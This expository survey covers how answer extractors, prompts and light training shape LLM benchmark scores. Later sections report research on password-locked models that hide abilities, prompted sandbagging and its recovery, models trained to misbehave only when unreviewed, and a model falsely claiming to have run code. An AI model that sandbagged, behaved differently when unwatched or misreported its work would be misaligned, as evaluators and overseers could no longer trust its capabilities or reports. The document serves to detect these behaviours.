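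Longer instructions explain only part of the drop in accuracy with JSON. When Fan asked for the same information in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7% on those MATH problems, compared with 88.7% with the plain prompt and 52.5% with JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7% in prose, 62.3% with the plain prompt and 34.3% with JSON.

Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so models with spare capacity lose no accuracy. But Haiku and GPT-4o-mini lose accuracy for different reasons. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of Haiku's 100 JSON responses were cut off, and 45 of those were wrong. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens gave Haiku room to finish, and its accuracy rose to 84.0%, within 5 points of its accuracy with the plain prompt.

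Fan reports no extraction failures, but the extractor took the last number in the text whenever it could not find the answer field. A response that breaks off halfway through a calculation will nearly always contain a number, so it counts as a successful extraction even if the model never stated an answer.

GPT-4o-mini's responses were not cut off at either limit, and the extra tokens raised its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. But its reasoning got worse under the JSON prompt. Fan examined 25 problems that the model solved with the plain prompt but not with the JSON prompt, and found skipped reasoning, wrong approaches and arithmetic errors in roughly equal numbers.

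GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with only a reasoning field and an answer field, close to its 59.0% with the plain prompt in the same set of runs. Accuracy fell to 47.1% when the prompt asked for an approach and a list of separate steps, and to 36.3% with the full set of fields. In another experiment, the model reasoned freely first and then filled in fields much like those in the 47.1% version. It scored 56.7%, so both the number of fields and the need to fill them in while reasoning seem to matter. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) builds this order into the software that generates the text, which lets the model reason freely until it writes certain trigger tokens and then enforces the format.

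The claim that strong models lose nothing is less secure. When Fan later repeated the full JSON test on Sonnet, the model scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the earlier runs, while its results under the other prompts stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's servers. The stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, a difference that could be due to chance.

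The result of about 34% on the hardest MATH problems is the relevant one if a product needs GPT-4o-mini to reason inside the full set of fields. About 60% is the better estimate of how many of those problems the model can solve.

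## The same outputs read by two answer extractors

The study by Lyu compares base models with successors trained from them with RLVR. Both models in a pair answer the same questions under the same prompt, and several extractors score the saved outputs. The method also works for comparing two prompts, because it needs only two sets of outputs for the same questions. The effect size found for models does not apply to prompts, so an evaluator has to measure it for each pair of prompts.

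### One set of outputs, four different gains

A school science question in ARC-Challenge asks for the average speed of a girl who ran 100 metres. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its successor ended with "Anna's average speed is" and the letter B inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box around an answer. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers counts the first as wrong.

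Lyu scored both models' outputs on 500 ARC-Challenge questions with extractors copied from public code and with one written for the study.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain after RLVR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's own | The box, or a stated answer such as "the answer is B" | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
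| simple-evals | A line such as "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

Lyu's own extractor probably still overstates the improvement. It found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with only 7 of the successor's. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter in 43 of those 56, usually because the model had written out the chosen option on a separate line. Counting those 43 answers would raise the base model's score by 8.6 points. Language models that read the full responses to 80 of the questions scored both models at 90%. A sample of 80 could miss a difference of a few points, but nearly all of the 30.6-point gain seems to be format gain.

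The loss under simple-evals has a similar cause. That extractor looks for a line that its own prompt requests but Lyu's prompts did not. In 14 of 25 comparisons on multiple-choice tests, it scored the trained model at exactly 0%. Across all of Lyu's combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains that different extractors found in the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points, or about 10 when simple-evals is excluded.

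### The pooled result

Lyu repeated this on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The models had trained on mathematics, and developers often cite gains on such tests as evidence that the training transfers to other subjects. The pooled result includes only comparisons in which a public extractor showed a clear gain and Lyu's extractor found answers in at least half of each model's outputs, at rates no more than 20 points apart.

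This left 46 comparisons from four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. The average reported gain, measured with the public extractors, was 22.5 points. With Lyu's extractor, the average gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain, rather than only those with clear gains, lowers this figure to 75%.

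The models differed in where they wrote their answers. Among multiple-choice outputs that Lyu's extractor could read, 27% of the base models' outputs contained a box, compared with 58% of their successors'. When the base models didn't use a box, they usually stated the answer in ordinary text. The difference was wider (35% and 82%) on questions where neither model reached the token limit, so cut-off outputs do not explain it.

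On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed at least 96% of their readable answers. The extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain there, even though the training was on mathematics, because the base models left few readable answers outside the box for training to move.

### Checks on the 82%

Lyu wrote the extractor behind the main result, so the extractor's rules could have produced the finding. As a check, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 read 2,720 of the responses without being given the answer key or the name of the model that wrote each response. Claude Opus 5.5 settled their disagreements. Under this scoring, 77% of the reported gain was format gain, with an interval of 70% to 85%.

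These readers agreed with the extractor on 98.6% of the responses where it had found a letter. Most disagreements came from responses where it had found none. The readers found the right answer in 52% of those responses from the trained models and 39% of those from the base models, which is why the improvement from training was larger under their readings than under the extractor's. The result was inconclusive by the criteria for agreement that Lyu had set in advance. No person has read the responses, so the check also depends on language models reading them correctly.

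The main study used two prompts. One asked for the final letter in a box, and the other had no format instruction, although the default system prompt for two of the four pairs already asked for a box. The format share was 79% with the request and 86% without it. A lower share with the request is expected, because base models use the box more often when asked. Even when both were asked, the trained models used it more often than the base models.

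The choice of public extractor made a larger difference. The format share was 85% and 83% for the two extractors that read only boxes, but 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text.

### Where the result changes

In a pilot, Lyu tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and one successor on MMLU with a different prompt that requested the boxed letter in the system message. Only 31% of the successor's gain was format gain, compared with 88% and 86% for the same pair and benchmark under the main study's prompts. Calling the remaining 69% better answers would be misleading, because Lyu's extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's outputs and 24% of the successor's. When it found one, the two models were right almost equally often, 55.8% and 56.7% of the time.

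The successor therefore scored higher under Lyu's extractor almost entirely because it stated an answer more often. As in the self-correction tests, the base model may have failed to state some answers because it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. The pilot allowed only 1,024 new tokens, half the main study's limit.

The 82% format share also does not hold for the one larger pair with enough clear gains to analyse. For Qwen2.5-32B and a successor trained with a different recipe, DAPO, the format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had said beforehand that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. One pair is not enough to tell whether size, the recipe or the particular base model caused the difference.

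The format share can be small even when a public extractor finds no answer in most outputs, as happened with the 32B models. When the prompt didn't ask for a boxed answer, the base model almost never gave one, and its successor did so in only 15% of outputs. The MATH extractor found answers in at most 3% of the base model's outputs and 12% to 19% of the successor's, and it measured gains of 10 to 12 points from those few answers. Lyu's extractor found answers in most of the outputs and measured gains of about the same size, although largely from different answers.

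Lyu did not break down any published gain. The four pairs behind the 82% all come from the SimpleRL family of releases, and the three built on Qwen models account for over 98% of the reported gain. Lyu also applied box-first extractors to benchmarks on which their own developers do not use them. SimpleRL-Zoo describes an evaluation script built on the Qwen2.5-Math code, which finds some unboxed answers, so 82% is not an estimate for its published scores. Published scores could still include format gain, because 13 of the 17 comparable results in Lyu's survey of recent releases came from answers extracted from generated text.

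### Strict and lenient scores during training

Two other teams trained models themselves and scored the outputs both strictly and leniently. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their strict score required the right answer in the trained format, while the lenient score accepted it in any format. A short period of training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of outputs in the trained format from 9.2% to 53.3%. The lenient score changed much less.

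Du and colleagues then produced a similar rise without training the base model. They strengthened patterns in its internal activity that training had amplified, mostly those linked to formatting and the layout of steps. This raised the strict score to 19.2% and use of the format to 60.0%, while the lenient score again changed little.

After 2,000 more training steps, however, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98.3% of outputs used the trained format. The model had learned the format first and then begun to give more correct answers. A format share measured after training may therefore depend partly on how long training lasted.

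Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) used human readers as well as two extractors in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K to report its answer after four hash signs. The strict extractor accepted only an answer after those signs, while the lenient one used the last number in the text if no answer followed them. Training raised the strict score by 64.3 points but the lenient score by only 4.6.

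People read a sample of the responses and judged which answer the model had committed to in each. The estimated gain from their judgments was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how they counted unresolved cases. This is close to the lenient result, but the sample was too small to confirm that result because the full interval runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30. The evidence that strict scoring exaggerated the gain is much stronger, since the strict gain exceeded the human estimate by 34 points even at the lower end of the interval for that difference.

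### The same effect when only the prompt changes

Chang and colleagues also tested the effect of prompts directly by giving the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B model three versions of the GSM8K prompt. Each lenient score in the table is the strict score plus the gap the paper reports.

| Prompt | Strict score (%) | Lenient score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 11.1 | 70.8 |
| Rephrased | 54.4 | 70.7 |
| With one example | 55.5 | 68.7 |

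The lenient scores barely changed with the rephrased prompt and fell by about 2 points with the example, so the entire strict gain came from formatting. An evaluator with only the strict scores would wrongly conclude that a better prompt had drawn out a great deal of mathematical ability. The last-number rule also makes mistakes, this is only one small model, and neither change is the same as adding a role or asking for steps.

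These results help explain earlier reports that models are very sensitive to prompt wording. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, an early source for this claim, Sclar and colleagues (2024) report that small changes in prompt format can greatly affect performance without changing the meaning. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Lyu, Hua and colleagues (2025) trace much of this sensitivity to scoring rules, including rigid matching of extracted answers. However, scoring cannot explain every effect of wording. In the 2022 tests by Kojima and colleagues, asking for steps greatly raised arithmetic scores whichever phrase they used to obtain the final answer.

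The extractor can matter even more for reasoning models, which often consider several answers in one long response. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored five such models in several ways. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for four of them, in percent. R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Way of finding the answer | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
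|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule from a widely used test program | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Looser rule from the same program | 33.3 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Rule with more answer phrases | 89.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Prompt that requests a format, with a matching rule | 93.5 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
| Second request for the answer | 95.0 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

R1-Qwen3-8B appears to lead Qwen3-32B by 52 points under the looser rule, but trails it by 4 points when the models receive a second request for the answer. The row with the requested format mixes two effects, because the new instruction changes both the prompt and the rule for reading the output.

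For the last row, Jo and colleagues used a second prompt to ask for the answer, as in the 2022 tests, with the model's reasoning mode off. This extra pass could act as a self-review and solve some questions that the first response left unsolved. To check this, they had other models produce the final answer on MMLU. Qwen3-32B scored 86.3% to 86.9% when models of about a billion parameters or fewer produced the final answer, and 87.1% when it produced the answer itself. Models that small could hardly have solved so many MMLU questions on their own, so most of the answers must have been clear from Qwen3-32B's response.

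The second model can also contribute its own knowledge. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it gave its own final answers, but 71% to 73% when one of the three Qwen3 reasoning models gave them. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend using the tested model for both steps. They also point out that this method ranks the Qwen3 models by size, as expected. This is weak support, because using the ranking to validate the scores assumes that the ranking is right.

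According to Lyu's summary, Molfese and colleagues found in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) that fixed extraction rules often underestimate models' performance on multiple-choice questions, and that extractors based on language models make systematic errors.

### Answers with missing parts

A better extractor can't recover something the model never wrote, which matters for questions that ask for several values or have more than one correct option. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,466 Korean exam questions with images, including some of this kind. Like Lyu's study, it compares models rather than prompts. It tests two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B, one trained to reason at length before answering and one not.

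The reasoning version scored 37.8% overall and the other version 35.7%. Lee and colleagues read questions that only the reasoning version got right and found the clearest gains where an answer had several parts. The other version often gave only some of the parts, even after solving the problem correctly. Even if a careful reader finds the missing part in the working, they may still have to mark the answer incomplete because the question asked for all the parts. Adding "give every part of the answer" to the plain prompt would help separate this kind of gain from better problem solving.

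Longer reasoning also caused the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues read 25 mathematics and statistics questions that the reasoning version got wrong and the other version got right. In 18 of them, the reasoning version often had a plausible or partly correct solution but stopped before giving a fully resolved answer. A language model scored the benchmark's answers and agreed with human judges on 88% to 98% of sampled outputs, depending on the model tested.

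### Checking the extractor at each prompt level

Lyu recommends three practices, which also work for prompt escalation. The first is to name the extractor behind each score. Evaluators should also state what the extractor does when it finds no answer, since extractors differ on this. When the Open-Reasoner-Zero extractor is applied to a whole response that has no boxed answer, it returns the entire text. Lyu's scoring then compares the first character with the key, so a response that begins with the word "Answer" counts as choosing option A.

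The second practice is to report the extraction rate at every prompt level. As with refusals, the score is this rate multiplied by the accuracy on the outputs where the extractor finds an answer. If that accuracy stayed at 80%, a rise in the extraction rate from 50% to 90% would raise the score from 40% to 72%.

A lower extraction rate can also explain a fall in the score. In another of Lyu's pilots, the successor to Llama-3.1-8B scored 19 points below its base model across 100 questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The extraction rate fell from 90% to 68% on ARC-Challenge and from 70% to 38% on MMLU. Among readable answers, the successor was right 75.5% of the time and the base model 73.8%. This comparison is only suggestive, because one model's readable answers may come from easier questions than the other's.

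The rate is more informative if it counts only explicit answers, not numbers picked up by a last-number fallback like the one in Fan's study. Asking for the same format at every prompt level helps, but some models may not comply. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers, then asked it to put them after four hash signs instead. Before training, 95% of its responses followed that request. After training, the share was 35 to 74 percentage points lower in four of five runs and slightly higher in the fifth.

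An answer in the requested place may still differ from the one the model worked out. Chang and colleagues trained a model to give its final answer after hash signs. On MATH-500, 67 of its 500 responses had the right value in a box but a wrong one after the signs. In one case the model worked out −50, boxed it and then reported 50. A strict extractor finds an answer in all 67 responses and marks it wrong, so these errors don't lower the extraction rate.

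The third practice, scoring the same outputs with a second extractor, can expose such cases. The second extractor should accept clear answers in any common form but not guess at unclear ones. In one of Lyu's tests, a permissive extractor found answers in 80% of the base model's outputs and nearly all of the successor's, which gave a gain of 14.2 points. Lyu's stricter rules found answers in 93% and 96% of the same outputs, which gave a gain of 3.8 points. If two extractors disagree this much, the evaluator should read a sample of the responses where they differ, without knowing which prompt produced each one. Evaluators can also check old results this way if they kept the outputs.

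## Models whose hidden capability is known in advance

Rescoring saved outputs shows whether a model gave the right answer, but not whether it could have. If an elicitation method finds no hidden ability in an ordinary model, the evaluator cannot tell whether the method failed or the model had none. Researchers therefore test these methods on models they have trained to withhold an ability. They know how well such a model can do, so they can measure how much of the ability each method recovers.

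### A model with a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes the model exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating single French words into English, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary is not. A capability the model possesses is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out.

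Researchers know of only a few natural cases of hidden capability, so Greenblatt and colleagues created their own. They fine-tuned capable models to imitate a much weaker model by default and to use their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers then tried to recover that ability without the password.

Suppose a locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, and a method raises the score without the password to 50% (invented figures). The method has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75%. With an ordinary model, the evaluator would see the rise from 20% to 50% but would not know that another 10 points were available.

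### One demonstration or several hundred

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations, which are questions paired with good answers. The last column compares each model's accuracy after fine-tuning with its accuracy when given the password.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Source of demonstrations | Accuracy after training |
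|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek coding model | GPT-4 | Close to full |
| MATH | 12,500 | DeepSeek mathematics model | GPT-4 | Close to full |
| Explaining a bug in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek coding model | Reference explanations | Well below full |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Answer key | Close to full |

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One solved programming problem can't contain what a model needs to solve hundreds of others, so training on it must have released an ability the model already had. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single letter gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize.

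The demonstrations didn't have to cover every kind of question, since training on one area of mathematics recovered performance in the others. When a model was locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations from one usually helped with the other. Results across MMLU subjects were less consistent.

These models are much less informative about prompting. Ordinary prompts fail on them by design, and the training for MMLU taught the model to keep answering badly even after seeing a correctly solved example. Greenblatt and colleagues call their models a poor fit for testing prompt-based methods because they made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts. A prompt that recovered the ability might therefore show only that the lock was weak.

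### Training that missed an ability

Weak demonstrations recovered only part of the ability, no matter how many were used. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a less capable model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their own full accuracy. An evaluator would easily mistake that accuracy for the models' limit.

Good demonstrations can also fail if the model can't imitate them well. This probably happened with the bug explanations, where training on the reference answers left a large gap. Nearly all of that gap closed when the training data instead came from the strong model, which the locked model had already learned to imitate.

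Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. The locked model wrote answers, a program scored them, and the model trained on the best ones. One version generated 640 answers in each of 50 rounds. It recovered most of the hidden performance on code and bug explanations, but only if the locked model's default answers were good enough. It did worse on MATH, where the default answers imitated a model that was very bad at the task. If each answer has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, a round of 640 has about a 47% chance of producing any correct answer to learn from.

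Another test trained the models on the weak model's own poor answers, which should have recovered no hidden capability. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so training can weaken a lock even when the examples contain nothing useful. The effect was small compared with that of good demonstrations.

### Newer tests of prompts and light training

A prompt can also suppress an ability without any training. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to answer MMLU questions correctly, then gave them a reason to sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than they could, by answering wrongly. They compared the models' internal activity under the two prompts to find the attention heads (components that carry information between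 tokens) whose links to related heads had weakened most.

Switching off a small share of these heads at the end of the prompt recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off random sets of the same size. It lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points. The method uses no demonstrations and changes no parameters, so it could hardly have taught the models the answers. But choosing the heads required a prompt that already revealed the ability, and an evaluator looking for a hidden capability does not have one.

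For suppression through training, Niyigaba and colleagues used two types of model that Hofstätter and colleagues built for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). One is password-locked, and the other, called circuit-broken, is trained differently to withhold the ability. Testing both is useful because a method that recovers the ability in one type may not work on the other.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) directly compared prompting with light training, although they studied behaviours rather than abilities. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the response. One version left obvious risks out of its advice. Each of the five had a control version that behaved well under the same prompts.

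Ten prompt-based tests, each with 100 responses per model, did not distinguish the five models with a hidden bad behaviour from their controls. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned all ten models on examples of the behaviour, updating only 5% of the trainable parameters. Each model with the hidden behaviour now showed it more than its control did. Updating too few parameters taught neither model anything, and updating too many let the control catch up.

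They also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it did not run, but an earlier team needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. After training with 5% of the parameters, the model showed the false claims at 64% of the level it reached with full training, and the other two behaviours at 0%.

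Developers presumably train models against angry outbursts and drug recommendations, which might explain why those were harder to learn. However, the method also worked with harmless controls, such as answering English questions in Greek. That test used Gemma3-27b, which tends to express distress in long conversations. Gemma needed at least 25% of the parameters to learn to answer in Greek about as fully as it did with all of them, but only 5% to learn to express distress. Gemma can presumably write Greek, so a behaviour being hard to learn doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. The model may just seldom use it in that situation. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often their method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

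### Few parameters, few examples

This method assumes that eliciting an existing ability should take less training than teaching a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) tested how few parameters need training. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

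A hundred 32-bit parameters hold 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. This is far too little to store a large body of new facts, so most of the knowledge behind the improvement must already have been in the model. But it is enough to shift a base model towards the form of answer that the grader expects, so some of the improvement may be format gain, though the number of parameters alone can't show how much.

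*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) varied the size of the model instead. After training on only 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of solutions they had not trained on. They had apparently learned what such solutions look like without learning to solve the problems. This suggests the 29 examples drew on an ability that only the larger model already had, but larger models may also learn more from each example.

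### Measuring what training adds, in bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a model learns from its training examples that also helps on new ones. The measure starts from the model's surprise at each correct answer, which is −log₂ p bits if the model gives that answer probability p. The surprise is 1 bit when p is one half, 2 bits when p is one quarter, and 0 bits when p is 1.

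The evaluator records this cost for each of n training examples just before the model trains on it. After all training has finished, the evaluator measures L, the average cost per example on new questions. Excess description length, or EDL, is the difference between the two totals:

EDL = (cost₁ + cost₂ + … + costₙ) − n × L

The first total is the length of the message needed to send all the answers to someone who has an identical copy of the model and trains it on each answer as it arrives. The second is the length of the message needed, after training, to send the answers to the same number of new questions. The difference is the information the model has learned and can use on other questions.

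One of the paper's toy models uses random labels. Suppose there are 100 training questions with four options each and randomly chosen "correct" letters. A model that gives each option a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits per question, or 200 bits in total. Since there is no pattern to learn, its loss on new questions after training, L, is also 2 bits per question. The EDL is therefore 200 − 100 × 2 = 0. The model may have memorized all 100 letters, but they don't help it with anything else. If memorizing them makes it overconfident on new questions, L rises above 2 bits and the EDL becomes negative.

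Suppose the letters follow a rule, and two models both start at 2 bits per question and finish at 0.1 (again, invented figures). The first already encodes the rule but needs five examples before it applies it. Its losses over the 100 examples add up to 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.1 = 19.5 bits, so its EDL is 19.5 − 10 = 9.5 bits. The second has to learn the rule, and its loss falls steadily over the 100 examples. Its losses add up to about 105 bits, so its EDL is about 95. The two models' accuracies would match both before and after training, but the second gained about ten times as much information from training.

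If training elicits an ability, Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows, because later examples add little. If training instead teaches an ability with several parts, they expect that the EDL per example may rise at first, because the model needs to see most of the parts before it can handle new questions.

In one reported test, the researchers knew which model already had the skill. Teaching a model multiplication in a different notation beforehand reduced the information it needed for the main task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) likewise reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and that a few bits from one example are sometimes enough for a model to reach much of its best performance.

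Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can have such a large effect by imagining a learner choosing among several rules it already knows. If only one of 16 equally likely rules predicts "yes" for a question, the answer "yes" carries 4 bits of information and identifies the rule. They also suggest that a yes-or-no answer can carry this much information on average, which is wrong because the average can't exceed 1 bit. In this example the average is about a third of a bit, since the answer will usually be "no". A long written solution can carry much more, which fits the contrast between code and MMLU in the password experiments.

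EDL does not automatically separate ability from format. Models usually learn a format from few examples, and the resulting burst of improvement early in training can look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the answer tokens, or first putting all outputs in a standard form. EDL also depends on the training procedure, so comparisons are fair only if the procedure stays the same.

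### From locked models to ordinary ones

A locked model differs from an ordinary model that does badly on a plain prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained the strong model on the task before making the locked version, so the hidden ability was well practised, and a simple condition controlled it. In an ordinary model, the ability may be only partly formed or tied to particular contexts. Greenblatt and colleagues say their results are less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging, and most failures of a plain prompt are presumably accidental.

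The way they installed the lock may also have made it easy to remove. To check this, they trained very small models on an artificial task, some with the lock from the start and others with it added later by fine-tuning. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the same amount of capability, but still only a small number.

Hidden capability could also be easier to elicit from ordinary models, at least by prompting, because nobody has trained them to keep failing when the prompt changes. In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised arithmetic scores without any fine-tuning. Results from locked models may therefore understate how well prompting works on ordinary models and overstate how well light training works on them.

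There is some evidence that models can develop an ability before ordinary requests can elicit it, even when nobody has deliberately hidden it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. At first the models produced something close to one of the combinations they had seen. Later in training, the researchers could make the models produce small blue circles by changing the models' internal activity, well before the ordinary request worked. Park and colleagues only hypothesize that this result extends to other generative models, and generating images of circles is very different from generating language.

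### When prompts fail and light training succeeds

Suppose an ordinary model scores 20% under every prompt an evaluator tries and 60% after fine-tuning on ten demonstrations. If the test is meant to estimate what someone who can fine-tune the model could do with it, the prompted score is too low.

By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model had the ability only if some untried prompt would have reached 60%. The result doesn't show that such a prompt exists, because successful training doesn't produce one. For Qwen's false claims about running code, however, the separate search had already found the prompts.

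The result also doesn't show that 40 points of ability were hidden, since some of the rise may be format gain. To check, the evaluator can rescore the original outputs and also fine-tune a second copy of the model on examples that have the right format but poor answers. If the second copy's score rises nearly as much, the gain did not depend on the correct content of the demonstrations. The next section discusses training on random rewards, which extends this kind of control.

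An evaluator can separate eliciting from teaching by testing the model on material that the demonstrations do not cover. If ten algebra solutions also raise the model's geometry score, they probably didn't teach it geometry. The evaluator can also give the same ten examples to a similar model that is known to lack the ability, which should gain much less from them. Eliciting and teaching can still overlap, because a model may already have most of the parts of a skill and learn the last one from the demonstrations.

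If light training also fails, there is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, but how much stronger depends on the training. In the password experiments, weak demonstrations and reinforcement learning from a poor starting point both failed to recover abilities that the models were known to have.

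## Correct answers a model can reach but does not give

Repeated sampling can reveal unused ability in an ordinary model without further training. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into two scores and used them to examine what training changes.

### Two scores for the same questions

The first score measures what the model answers by default. For question i, dᵢ is 1 if the default procedure gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. The second score measures the result of a search. The model produces K candidate answers, and oᵢ(K) is 1 if at least one of them is right. Averaging over n questions gives:

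D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

O_K = (o₁(K) + o₂(K) + … + oₙ(K)) / n

D is the share of questions with a realized answer. O_K, which Li and colleagues call the reachable ceiling, is the share with a reachable answer. It depends on the prompt, the search method and K.

The table gives some of their results in percent. Each row covers 150 questions, with eight samples per question for the last two columns.

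| Model and test | Default answer | Majority vote of eight | Any of eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 13.3 | 18.7 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 20.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 32.7 | 32.7 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 84.0 | 86.0 | 92.7 |

On GSM8K, Llama answered 20 questions correctly by default and 28 by majority vote, but at least one of its eight samples was correct for 67 questions. The low default score is specific to this setup. Pushkin and colleagues got 67.3% from the instruction-tuned version of the model by prompting it with only the question.

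Llama's chance of answering correctly also varied a lot between questions. If it had been 13.3% on every question, eight attempts would have included a right answer on about 68% of them, well above the 44.7% that Li and colleagues found. Many questions must have had a success rate close to zero.

### What the answer key contributes

Anyone can take a majority vote without knowing the right answer, but picking out a correct attempt requires the answer key. Suppose a model attempts the pencil problem eight times and answers 28 five times and 14 three times. The vote selects 28, and only someone who already knows that the answer is 14 can select it instead. Llama's 44.7% therefore overstates what a user who doesn't know the answers could get from the model. Of the 47 questions that the search added to the default score, voting recovered a net 8. The ceiling is closer to usable ability on tasks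 where software can check each candidate, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

Guessing also raises the ceiling on multiple-choice tests, although a majority vote over blind guesses among four options stays near 25%. On ARC-Challenge, Llama missed 16% of the questions by default. Eight blind guesses at each missed question would have raised its ceiling to about 98%, so the actual ceiling of 92.7% is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

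Li and colleagues also searched by changing which of a model's layers ran for each question. In all 43 settings they compared, choosing layers at random found at least as many right answers as methods designed to find good combinations. With 200 random choices, Llama-3.2-3B reached a ceiling of 100% on ARC-Challenge, and 200 blind guesses would too. When Li and colleagues tried to pick the right candidate without the answer key, almost all the gain disappeared.

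The record for each question is the most useful information for prompt escalation, because it shows whether the answers a model gives only with a stronger prompt were already reachable with the plain one.

### Favouring one answer and writing another

A model can assign the highest probability to the right option when software compares the options directly, yet write a different answer. Li and colleagues studied six such cases in models with 0.5 to 31 billion parameters. In each case, they switched off one MLP block, a component that processes each token's internal representation separately. This corrected 68% to 92% of the selected failures and made at most 12% of a separate set of right answers wrong. Switching off the attention component in the same layer corrected at most 36% of the failures.

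Random switching is unlikely to explain the corrections, because it would also have made many right answers wrong, and very few right answers changed. It was a concern in two of the six cases, which used PIQA, where each question has only two options and any change to a wrong answer makes it right. The results are good evidence that the models already favoured the right answer internally and that one component kept them from giving it, although finding the failures still required the answer key.

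### What RLVR changes

Li and colleagues then compared base models with their trained successors on DART, a collection of mathematics problems. The table gives percentages, based on 300 questions with 200 samples each for Qwen and 150 questions with 64 samples each for OLMo.

| Model and training | Default, before | Default, after | Ceiling, before | Ceiling, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, RLVR (DAPO) | 55.0 | 69.7 | 96.0 | 82.7 |
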